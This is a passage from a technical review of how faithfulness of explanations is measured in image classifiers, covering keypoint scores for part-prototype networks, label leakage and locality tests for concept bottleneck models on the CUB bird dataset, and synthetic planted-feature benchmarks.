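| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 | 32.4–48.5 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 | 39.9–61.4 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 | 46.8–63.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' own network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 | 56.5–72.0 |

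The five existing networks have the same consistency ranking on every backbone, so the ranking is reliable across backbones. The scores also show a weakness in ProtoPNet, since fewer than a third of its prototypes were consistent on any backbone. Later papers adopted both scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) uses them to measure prototype quality, and *OPAL* (2026) reports 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability.

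The stability score has a flaw, because it counts a box as a match if it contains no keypoints both before and after the noise is added. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, tested ProtoPNet with a vision transformer backbone and three prototypes per species. Only 0.77 per cent of the prototypes were consistent, but stability was 68.40 per cent. In example pictures with this backbone, ProtoPNet's maps mostly highlighted the background, so empty boxes probably explain much of that stability.

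The consistency formula, as printed, also counts a hidden part as missed. A bird in profile shows only one wing, so a prototype that always matches the visible wing would match the left wing in some photographs and the right in others, and could fail for that reason alone. Carmichael and colleagues use a version of the formula that accounts for visibility.

### What a 72-pixel box can tell apart

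These networks usually take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, often cropped to the bird. A box 72 pixels on a side covers about a tenth of that area, so if placed at random it would contain a given keypoint about one time in ten. A prototype is therefore very unlikely to reach the 80 per cent threshold by chance. But the box is too large to show which part of the head a prototype matches.

Seven of the 15 keypoints lie on the head or just below it: the beak, forehead, crown, nape, throat and two eyes. Suppose all 30 test photographs of a species show the bird facing left, with the beak 28 pixels to the left of the eye and the nape 26 pixels to the right. The box reaches 36 pixels from its centre in each direction, so it contains the eye whether it is centred on the beak or on the nape. A prototype that peaks on the beak in some photographs and on the nape in others therefore passes as consistent.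 A box 36 pixels wide would exclude the eye in both cases, so the test could distinguish the two.

The next table shows four invented prototypes at both box sizes, assuming no other keypoint lies within 36 pixels of the tail. The upper rows give the share of photographs in which the box contains the most frequent part.

| Where the prototype peaks in 30 photographs | 36-pixel box | 72-pixel box |
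|---|---|---|
| Eye 27, background 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Beak 15, nape 12, background 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Wing 23, tail 7 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Breast 18, tail 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Consistency score, threshold 0.8** | **25%** | **50%** |
| **Consistency score, threshold 0.7** | **50%** | **75%** |
| **Consistency score, threshold 0.6** | **75%** | **100%** |

The same four prototypes score anywhere from 25 to 100 per cent. Using one setting for every network doesn't make the comparison fair, because the larger box helps only the prototype that moves around the head. A network with many head prototypes gains more from the larger box than one whose prototypes are spread over the body.

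A prototype that always peaks on the head also passes the keypoint test, regardless of which feature it computes there. It might respond to the shape of the beak or to the contrast between a dark head and a pale sky. It might even respond to the colour of the whole bird, because the grid cell can depend on the entire photograph. The head is also a problem in keypoint tests of named concepts, where it can stand in for other parts.

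The consistency score does not penalise repetition. If all ten prototypes of a species peaked on the head, the score would be perfect. Zhu and colleagues measure repetition with a distinctiveness score, which is 1 minus the average IoU between the boxes of a species' prototypes. They compared their network with Huang and colleagues' on the same vision transformer, with three prototypes per species. Huang and colleagues' network had a consistency of 67.83 per cent but a distinctiveness of only 25.67, while Zhu and colleagues' had a slightly lower consistency, 61.17, and a distinctiveness of 86.44.

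Labels spread more evenly over the bird would help. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds with five labelled parts (beak, eye, foot, tail and wing), only two of which are on the head.

Consistency scores also depend on the formula. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, a network trained to assign two altered views of a patch to the same prototype. Consistency on CUB was low for all three, though slightly better for PIP-Net, and they concluded that prototypes tend to cover several parts. But they replaced the threshold with an average over parts. If that average includes parts the prototype never matches, a low score is weak evidence that a prototype is inconsistent, because one that always covers only the beak scores 1/15, or 6.7 per cent,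 while one whose box covers the whole bird scores 100 per cent.

### Pixels outside the displayed region

A keypoint score depends on where the enlarged map peaks, so changing only how the map is displayed can change the score. Carmichael and colleagues replaced the enlargement with a map that marks the pixels each cell can depend on. This raised consistency from 44.1 to 69.5 per cent for one network with a VGG16 backbone, without changing the network.

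They also ran a more direct test, which starts from a random image and restores the photograph's pixels in the order given by the map. With a good map, the prototype's similarity should return to its original level after few pixels. For VGG16, this took 55.5 per cent of the pixels with the enlarged map and 32.0 per cent with the new one. The new map did better on this test for all ten networks they tried, and consistency rose for eight of them. This agreement is some evidence for the keypoint score. For ResNet50, though, consistency fell from 53.5 to 47.9, so the two measures rank the maps differently.

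Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether a prototype's similarity depends on pixels outside the region shown to the user. For each CUB test photograph, they took the most active prototype and drew a box around the highest tenth of its enlarged map. They left the pixels inside the box alone and changed those outside in 40 small steps, chosen to reduce the prototype's similarity as much as possible. They then measured four changes:

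- **Location change** is 1 minus the IoU between the boxes before and after.
- **Activation change** is the percentage by which the prototype's similarity falls.
- **Rank change** is the increase in the number of prototypes from other species that are more active than this one.
- **Accuracy change** is the drop in classification accuracy, in percentage points.

If the similarity depended only on the displayed region, activation would not change. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary networks with a ResNet34 backbone, then the result after the best version of a remedy that Sacha and colleagues propose. Lower values are better.

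| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 / 8.5 | 23.7 / 1.7 | 13.5 / 1.6 | 8.2 / 2.5 |
| TesNet | 16.0 / 9.0 | 3.4 / 0.1 | 2.9 / 0.4 | 5.8 / 1.9 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 / 30.0 | 11.2 / 8.4 | 4.5 / 4.1 | 4.8 / 3.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 / 20.7 | 6.5 / 1.7 | 12.7 / 6.2 | 12.1 / 4.9 |

The similarity score of ProtoPNet's most active prototype fell by almost a quarter even though nothing in the displayed region had changed. A keypoint test cannot detect this, because the map can peak on the beak while the score depends partly on the branch below. The stability score doesn't help either, because it adds noise to the whole photograph, both inside and outside the displayed region.

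These figures describe a worst case. Outside pixels can affect a prototype when someone changes them for that purpose, but the figures don't measure how much those pixels matter in an ordinary photograph. Many image networks are sensitive to such deliberate changes, whatever evidence they normally use.

The remedy passes each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's displayed region masked, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. It also hides random rectangles in half of the training photographs. For TesNet, hiding rectangles without the second pass worked best. The second pass adds about 40 per cent to training time, but the versions in the table classified unaltered photographs at least as accurately as the ordinary networks. Because the remedy changes training, it can't correct the explanations of a network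 already in use.

### Keypoints and human judgement

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, 2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to judge prototypes from networks trained on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. In one task, workers judged whether a prototype's highlighted patch contained identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. In another, they judged whether the region the prototype matched in a new photograph showed the same concept. The table gives their answers and the keypoint scores for ResNet34, all in per cent.

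| Network | Keypoint consistency | Prototype acceptable to workers | Match acceptable to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 53.3 | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 89.6 | 35.0 |

TesNet comes first in every column. For prototypes, the workers' order of the other four networks is the exact reverse of the keypoint order. One likely reason is that workers judged each prototype from a single picture, which can show a clear head even if the prototype matches wings and feet in other photographs. ProtoTree's keypoint score may also be unfairly low because the formula assumes each prototype belongs to one species.

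The judgements of matches are closer to what consistency measures, and they agree somewhat better with the keypoint scores. The rank correlation is 0.5, but five networks are too few to conclude much from this. The studies also used different backbones, and only one included cars and mammals in these figures. Even so, the studies found that many prototypes fail to match the same thing from one photograph to the next.

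The workers' answers measure plausibility, so they can't show which score better reflects faithfulness. Workers were told to imagine someone pointing at the patch and saying that this is a bird "because of this part". As in the rails example, a prototype that faithfully showed background evidence would do badly with both workers and keypoints.

Huang and colleagues prefer keypoints because human studies are laborious, subjective and hard to reproduce. The concern about subjectivity is justified. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), participants' yes-or-no judgements of prototypes and explanations had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With keypoints, every research group can use the same labels for free, and anyone can rerun the calculation after changing a network.

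However, datasets without those labels would need to be annotated first. *OPAL* could report the two scores on only one of its five datasets, CUB. Human studies can also be fairly small. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people each answered 21 questions about whether a prototype kept showing the same part and 21 about which part it showed in a new image. The median participant took under nine minutes, or roughly 17 hours for the whole group. The study covered birds, cars and PartImageNet, a more varied collection of objects. On PartImageNet, participants rated all three methods similarly low.

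### Accuracy and the keypoint scores

Huang and colleagues also found that more accurate networks generally had higher consistency and stability. Within ProtoPNet, species with more consistent prototypes were easier to classify, and consistency rose during training. They argue that a network that classifies by comparing parts should show this pattern, because comparing one bird's head with another's stomach would cause mistakes. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the correlation is a confirmed prediction of the nomological network.

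A shared cause could produce the same pattern. Better features may improve both classification and the location of the peaks, without making the displayed region reflect what the network uses any more accurately. A species that usually appears in the same pose in photos may be easier to classify and may give more consistent keypoints. Almost anything that improves during training will also correlate with accuracy over time.

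Some of the results fit a shared cause of consistency and accuracy better than a direct link between them. ProtoTree had a consistency of 16.4 per cent with both a ResNet152 backbone pretrained on ImageNet and a ResNet50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, but its accuracy was 71.2 per cent with the first and 82.2 per cent with the second. ProtoPNet on the vision transformer reached 88.47 per cent accuracy with almost no consistent prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet to about 88 per cent accuracy on their seven animal classes with only one prototype per class, and the prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. A prototype only has to be closer to photographs of its own class than the other prototypes are, which doesn't require a resemblance people can see.

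Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because an accurate network can have a misleading display. In *OPAL*, removing two components of the network lowered accuracy only slightly but reduced both keypoint scores markedly. The scores therefore measure something besides accuracy, but a direct test, such as changing the pixels outside the displayed region, would be needed to show whether the full network's displays are also more faithful.

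## Concept bottleneck models: species-level labels and part keypoints

A concept bottleneck model's intermediate results are named concepts, whereas a prototype is a picture that people have to interpret. The model first predicts whether concepts such as "curved beak" or "black wing" are present in a photograph, then predicts the species from those concept scores. Most research on these models uses CUB, where two kinds of cheap annotation affect how good a model looks: a list of concepts applied to every photograph of a species, and the part keypoints.

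### From image to concepts to class

For a photograph $x$, the model computes

$$\hat{c} = g(x) \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The concept predictor $g$ gives each concept a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the class predictor $f$, often a single linear layer, predicts the species from those scores. Developers can train $g$ and $f$ separately, using the true concept labels as input to $f$; train $g$ first and then $f$ on its scores; or train both jointly to reduce errors on concepts and species.

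The design, which dates from 2020, is meant to let users read the concept scores behind a prediction and correct them. The literature calls this correction intervention. For example, a user who sees a black wing where the model has predicted a brown one can overwrite the score, and $f$ recomputes the species.

Both promises depend on $g$ computing each score from the feature it is named after. Suppose the "curved beak" score instead responds to the overall look of a species. The class predictor $f$ has then learned to treat that score as evidence of the species. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, a user who checks the beak and corrects the score gives $f$ a number with a different meaning from the one it had in training.

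Inspection can also fail because the class predictor receives information that the user doesn't see. The concept embedding model, a popular variant, computes both a score and a vector for each concept. It shows the user only the scores and passes the vectors to the class predictor.

### One list of concepts per species

*Concept Bottleneck Models* simplified CUB's 312 attribute labels by majority vote. If workers had marked an attribute in most photographs of a species, every photograph of that species got it, and otherwise none did. Dropping attributes that applied to too few species left 112 concepts. These labels are class-level. Other datasets, such as the 36,369 knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), have instance-level labels, so two knees with the same grade of arthritis can have different concept labels.

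Voting removes some of the workers' mistakes, but it also removes real differences between birds of one species. Males and females with different plumage get the same labels, and a bird whose legs are hidden still gets a leg colour. Because each species has a unique list of concepts, a model that recognises the species could get all 112 concepts right from a lookup table, even for parts that aren't visible in the photograph.

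Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels and the per-image labels agree on about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. Agreement rose to only 84 per cent when they kept just the labels workers were most certain about, which covered about 55 per cent of the pairs. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked a concept that is missing from the species list.

Even 82 per cent is not far above what a model could score by marking every concept absent. The 112 concepts fall into 28 mutually exclusive groups, such as the possible wing colours, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). If at most one concept in each group is present, marking them all absent is right at least 75 per cent of the time.

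In the audit, an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model each matched the species labels on about 95 per cent of pairs. A model that predicted exactly what the workers saw would match them on only 82 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy far above 82 per cent requires predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

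That is convincing for hidden parts but less so where the worker made a mistake, because a model that used the right evidence would then agree with the majority label. There are signs of such mistakes. When the audit trained the same two kinds of model on per-image labels, the models' predictions matched the species labels on 84 per cent of test pairs and the per-image labels on only 80 per cent. So a concept predictor that uses the right evidence could exceed 82 per cent, although it is hard to see how label noise alone could account for 95 per cent.

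### How much the concepts reveal about the species

The audit then tested how well the concepts identify a species by giving three kinds of classifier the true per-image labels for all 112 concepts, but no photographs. The test had to use per-image labels because the species lists would have revealed the species. The best classifier, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. The ordinary model reached 72.6 per cent from photographs and the embedding model 76.9 per cent, both with species labels.

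The 37.5 per cent is a reference point that a model can legitimately exceed. Because only one worker labelled each photograph, some labels are wrong, and more accurate labels would probably identify more species. A concept score can also reflect differences of degree that are visible in the photograph but lost in a yes-or-no label, such as how brown a breast is. A model that scores 70 per cent may therefore be using its concepts properly, but the labels alone can't explain its accuracy.

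To find out where the rest comes from, Saralajew and colleagues first tried using a linear classifier to predict the species from the displayed concept scores alone.

| Training labels and model | Model's own species accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from its concept scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Species labels, ordinary model | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Species labels, embedding model | 76.9 | 69.7 |
| Per-image labels, ordinary model | 58.2 | 57.2 |
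| Per-image labels, embedding model | 67.5 | 52.2 |

The embedding model's scores leave out information that its predictions use, especially with per-image labels. The same kind of classifier recovered nearly all of the missing accuracy from the model's vectors, so the vectors contain that information. The ordinary model's gaps are smaller, and may partly reflect differences in how its class predictor and the linear classifier were trained.

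But the scores themselves still identified far more species than the true labels did. The audit examined four design choices that could let species information into the scores. One is how much of the photograph each feature can depend on. In a standard network, each feature can depend on most or all of the image, so the audit compared standard networks with BagNets, whose features each depend on one small square patch. The next table shows models trained on species labels.

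| Network and training | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from concept scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches, concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet with 17-pixel patches, concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches, concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches, concepts and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |

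Most of the species information disappears when features depend only on small patches. Some of that loss comes from poor concept recognition, since a 9-pixel patch is too small to show a wing pattern, and the concept accuracy of 76.2 per cent is barely above what marking every concept absent would achieve. Changing the network may also change more than the patch size. The last row shows the effect of a second design choice, training the concept scores to help predict the species. Species accuracy rose by 12 points, but the scores became less accurate descriptions of the birds, with concept accuracy falling by 20 points.

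A third choice is how the model computes a score. The usual formula multiplies a feature vector $z$ by a weight vector $w_i$ for the concept:

$$s_i = w_i^{\top} z = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert \cos\theta_i$$

A long feature vector can raise many concept scores at once, even if it aligns poorly with each of them. In a standard model, the lengths accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and fixing both lengths cut species accuracy from 39.8 to 3.4 per cent. The audit's patch-based models avoid the problem by using only the cosine and giving each concept its own feature vector. That separation, the fourth choice, turned out to be necessary, since the 33-pixel model's concept accuracy fell from 90.4 to 77.2 per cent with a shared vector.

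With all four choices set to restrict species information, the concept scores predicted species with 43 per cent accuracy after training on species labels and 25 per cent after training on per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues place both figures within a "reference band" around 37 per cent but don't state its width, so the agreement is only rough.

### The concept trustworthiness score

Keypoints offer a cheap way to check whether a concept score depends on the right part of the bird. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, take a heat map for each concept and centre a 90-by-90-pixel box on its highest point. The concept trustworthiness score is the share of photographs in which the box contains the annotated part, averaged over concepts:

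$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}\mathbf{1}\left[r_c^{\mathrm{gt}}(x)\subseteq r_c(x)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the number of concepts, $I_c$ is the set of photographs that contain concept $c$, $r_c(x)$ is the box and $r_c^{\mathrm{gt}}(x)$ is the annotated location. The idea resembles the consistency score for prototypes but uses an even larger box, and the smaller box already made it hard to separate keypoints on the head.

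The table gives the range of scores, in per cent, across five convolutional backbones and three vision transformers. Hard models pass yes-or-no concept predictions to the classifier, label-free models get their concepts from a language model, and post-hoc models add concepts to a trained network.

| Model | Convolutional backbones | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 18.9–26.2 | 11.7–13.7 |
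| Hard | 20.6–28.1 | 10.4–15.8 |
| Label-free | 28.1–32.3 | 12.0–18.4 |
| Post-hoc | 34.1–46.4 | 10.7–16.2 |
| Huang and colleagues' full model | 62.8–70.5 | 42.4–47.2 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most concepts in the ordinary model are untrustworthy because the model infers them from unrelated regions. But the older models don't produce concept maps, so the benchmark generates the maps with Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM. A map that peaks in the wrong place may therefore reflect an error in Grad-CAM++ rather than in the model.

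The transformer results make this a serious worry. If the photographs are the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a box placed at random would contain a given keypoint up to 16 per cent of the time, and most of the older models' scores on transformers are lower than that. The low scores could come from a concept predictor that used the wrong part of the bird or from a map method that doesn't suit transformers.

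The new model gets its maps from built-in prototypes, so the benchmark compares maps that old and new models produce in different ways. One of the new model's training goals also pulls together the maps of concepts about the same body part and pushes apart those of different parts. This goal uses no keypoints, but it is close to what the score measures, and adding it raised the score on one backbone from 52.4 to 64.1.

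A more direct experiment measured concept accuracy after blacking out the relevant part. Accuracy fell further in the full model than in a version without its extra training goals, which supports the higher scores. The experiment left out the older models, for which Huang and colleagues show only a single photograph. Removing the bird's head from it lowered the ordinary model's probability of "grey forehead" only from 86.4 to 82.7 per cent. This example doesn't depend on a heat map, and it is more troubling than the low scores.

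### Tracing a score to a 33-pixel patch

The 2026 audit does not use Grad-CAM. In its most restricted model, each concept score is the highest cosine similarity at any location, and the features at each location depend on a single 33-by-33-pixel patch, so the patch that produced a score is known exactly. Saralajew and colleagues measured the distance from the centre of that patch to the keypoint for the concept's body part. They counted the patch as correct if the distance was within 15 per cent of what they call the bounding-box diagonal. However, their formula divides by the width of the cropped photograph, 224 pixels, so the limit is about 34 pixels.

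The evaluation included a concept only if it was present, the worker was fairly sure of it, the model had predicted it and its keypoint was visible. This left about 68,000 pairs for the model trained on species labels and 77,000 for the one trained on per-image labels. The table gives the share of correct locations.

| Part that the concept describes | Species labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
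| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.42 | 0.48 |

When a concept bottleneck model is trained on species-level labels, its scores for body, wing and tail concepts come mostly from the bird's head. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so whatever best identifies the species also best predicts all of its concepts, and for birds that is often the head. Limiting the model to small patches doesn't prevent this, because it can still use a patch that shows the head.

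The 0.80 for head concepts is poor evidence that they are well grounded, because a model that always peaked on the head would also do well on them. Someone who tested only head concepts would conclude that species labels give better explanations than per-image labels (0.80 versus 0.59), but the ranking reverses for the other parts.

Per-image labels help but don't solve the problem. A random location would be correct up to 7 per cent of the time, so the results for tails and legs are no better than chance. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and measured how often the peak lay closer to the right part. It did so 56.9 per cent of the time with per-image labels and 51.9 per cent with species labels, where chance is 50 per cent.

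### Accurate labels that never vary

Some species labels are wrong for the photograph, and the labels never vary within a species. An experiment with playing cards separates these two faults. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) generated images of three cards each, with the cards as concepts and the poker hand as the class. They made three versions of the dataset, all with correct labels. In two versions, the cards varied within a class. In the third, each class always had the same three cards, so a straight flush was always the two, three and four of hearts.

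Concept accuracy was above 99.9 per cent in every version, and highest where the cards never varied. In the heat maps for varied cards, 70 to 80 per cent of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. With fixed cards, the share was low for most concepts, though exceptions included the four of clubs, which appeared in more than one kind of hand. If three cards always appear together, a model cannot learn from the labels which one is the two of hearts. The maps may be imperfect, but Furby and colleagues used the same method on all versions, so imperfect maps are a less likely explanation for this contrast than for the one in the trustworthiness benchmark.

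The results on chest X-rays were less clear. The maps differed between concepts when the labels varied from image to image, but highlighted similar areas for all concepts when the labels were fixed. Yet fixed labels gave better overlap with radiologists' outlines for some concepts, such as lung opacity. Furby and colleagues suggest that a model that uses one region for every concept will score well on concepts found in that region, much as bird models do with the head.

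### Blurring the part

As a more direct test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part belonging to each concept that was present and recorded how far the concept score fell. For comparison, they blurred random areas and unrelated parts. They tested the 33-pixel model and the embedding model, both trained on species labels.

| Effect of blurring | 33-pixel model, scores from −1 to 1 | Embedding model, scores from 0 to 1 |
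|---|---|---|
| Fall in score, concept's own part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Fall in score, random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Fall in score, unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Species prediction changes, own part | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The 33-pixel model's scores are cosine similarities and the embedding model's are probabilities, so it would be wrong to say that the 33-pixel model responds thirteen times as strongly. Probabilities cover half the range of cosine similarities and flatten out near 0 and 1. If the raw score behind a probability falls from 6 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953. The models also used different backbones, cropping and sets of image–concept pairs.

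Comparisons within a column are safer. For the embedding model, blurring the correct part had almost the same effect on the concept score as blurring an unrelated one, but it changed the predicted species in nearly a fifth of cases. A user who saw only the concept scores would have little idea why the prediction had changed.

The 33-pixel model did respond more to the right part on average, but the effect was much larger for the head than for other parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135. This agrees with the keypoint results, which matters because the blurring test doesn't depend on where the score peaks.

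Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by blacking out parts of the bird. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully predicts it, and argue that changes elsewhere should not affect its score. On CUB, hiding the relevant part changed an ordinary model's concept scores by 0.113 on average, and hiding an irrelevant part changed them by 0.107. For an embedding model, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. In one example, hiding a bird's tail left the predicted tail colour unchanged.

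They also prove that if a concept is strongly correlated with enough others, a predictor can achieve low error on it using only those others. CUB with species labels is an extreme case, since its 112 concepts occur in just 200 combinations. In their experiments, training on a wider variety of combinations made predictions more stable.

Even these direct tests can rank models differently. On synthetic images of triangles and squares, hiding the relevant shape changed the ordinary model's score by 0.500, while hiding an irrelevant one changed it by only 0.052. For the embedding model, the changes were nearly equal, at 0.380 and 0.355. But when Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging change outside the relevant shape, they could move the ordinary model's score by 1.000, its full range, and the embedding model's by 0.724. The ordinary model is therefore better when the concern is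 missing evidence, but more vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

### Models built to improve locality

Several newer models try to tie each concept to the correct image region. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from label-free models and used CLIP to guide each concept towards matching patches. They scored three models on whether the Grad-CAM region contained a point on the annotated part, and on how far the concept score fell after they deleted that part.

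| Model, on CUB | Region contains the point (%) | Score remaining after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues' model | 72.4 | 79.3 |
| Label-free model | 65.3 | 87.2 |
| Model trained with detected boxes | 53.8 | 90.4 |

On CUB, the point test and the deletion test rank the three models identically. They also agree on a set of animal photographs when deletion is measured by the absolute fall in score. On cars, however, they rank the two older models in opposite orders, and on skin diseases the label-free model ranks first on the point test but second on deletion. The point test is therefore some guide to the ranking, but a poor guide to how strongly a model depends on the part. Even the best model on CUB kept almost four fifths of its concept score after the part was deleted.

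*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds concept maps into the model, so no separate method has to produce them. It still uses Grad-CAM for the rival models, which makes the comparison unequal, as in the trustworthiness benchmark. On a dataset with outlined attributes, its maps had slightly lower IoU than the best rival's, 16.2 to 17.1 per cent. They scored higher, 44.6 to 39.3, on a new measure that divides the overlap by the area of the map alone and so favours compact maps.

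Zhang and colleagues also tested corrections on CUB, and only their model improved when they replaced its predicted concepts with true ones. This test is closer to what users need than an overlap score. However, a complete set of corrections taken from the species lists identifies the species, so a model could benefit from it without having learned to recognise parts such as the wing or beak.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) instead links concepts to prototypes of image parts that people can inspect. But on CUB, according to Saralajew and colleagues, it treats the whole photograph as a single part, so it can't show whether a wing concept depends on the wing.

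### When extra information is harmless

Leakage occurs when a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat it as a threat to interpretability and propose ways to measure how much information leaks about the class and about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is benign, and even necessary when the concepts are incomplete. For example, if a dataset of animals has no concept for scales, a model restricted to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles.

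Benign leakage has to meet two conditions. The extra information $R$ should supply what the concepts $C$ leave out about the class $Y$, given the image $X$:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The information about each concept should also sit in its own part of the representation, so that correcting the concept doesn't destroy the rest. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga penalises species errors that remain after replacing every predicted concept with its true value.

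He tested this on CUB with only 22 of the concepts. One model's class predictor also received 500 unnamed inputs. That model reached 73.3 per cent species accuracy, against 47.6 per cent for a model restricted to the 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the restricted model and responded better to corrections. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about as many as two training runs of the restricted model shared.

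This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin correction. It is weaker evidence about whether the concepts are grounded in the photograph. The concept labels were still species-level, so a model can predict "yellow belly" from the bird's head, even if it represents that concept separately.

Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign and regard all of CUB as incomplete, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga calls the full set of 112 concepts complete by construction. Espinosa Zarlenga is right about the species-level labels, which identify every species, but Saralajew and colleagues are right about the per-image labels, which identify the species only 37.5 per cent of the time.

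Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would explain no more and be much less accurate. This is reasonable as long as users know the explanation is partial. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, the prediction may well depend on the 22 displayed concepts, but they are not sufficient to produce it.

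## Synthetic images in which the right answer is planted

With real bird photographs, nobody knows in advance whether a network will use the wing or the head. Researchers who generate their own images can decide which feature determines each label. That feature is the planted ground truth, and they can score a heat map against it without an annotator.

### Two meanings of ground truth

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the trained model's prediction. Researchers call both ground truth, but faithfulness concerns only the second. A planted answer describes the data, so it remains a proxy annotation until someone shows that the network uses the planted feature.

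*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, accepts planted answers as a test of faithfulness if the data allow exactly one rationale. That condition is hard to meet. In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues planted relevant objects both in the centre and at the edges of their images. A trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edges. An attribution map that highlighted every planted object would have matched the planted answer but included objects the network did not use.

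A network can also ignore a planted feature by treating one class as the default. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes this problem for networks that classify graphs. If graphs in class 0 contain pattern A and graphs in class 1 contain pattern B, a network can detect only B and answer 0 when B is absent, in which case no faithful explanation of the network would highlight A.

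High accuracy can sometimes prove that a network uses the planted feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took photographs of pairs of bird species and replaced their labels with coin flips. They then altered every image with one of the two new labels, for example by adding a watermark. The birds no longer predicted the labels, so a network that ignored the watermark could expect to be right only half the time. More generally, if each label stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, the expected accuracy without the watermark is at most

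$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

If $r$ is 0.8, a network that is reliably right 95 per cent of the time must be using the watermark, although it may also be using the bird.

An earlier dataset of dogs and birds lacked this safeguard. Each animal always appeared with its own kind of background, and the dataset's makers assumed the background was the only right answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on it could be accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both.

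They also point out that a network can use the absence of a mark. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the network may check only the top edge. The right answer therefore has to include every place where a mark could have appeared.

With labels assigned by coin flip, 70 of their 100 networks exceeded 95 per cent test accuracy. Nearly all of the attribution for those networks should have fallen in the altered region. SHAP came closest of five methods, putting an average of 69 per cent there. But the altered region covered an average of 40 per cent of the image, so a random map would have put about 40 per cent there.

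### SMERF and the baseball bat

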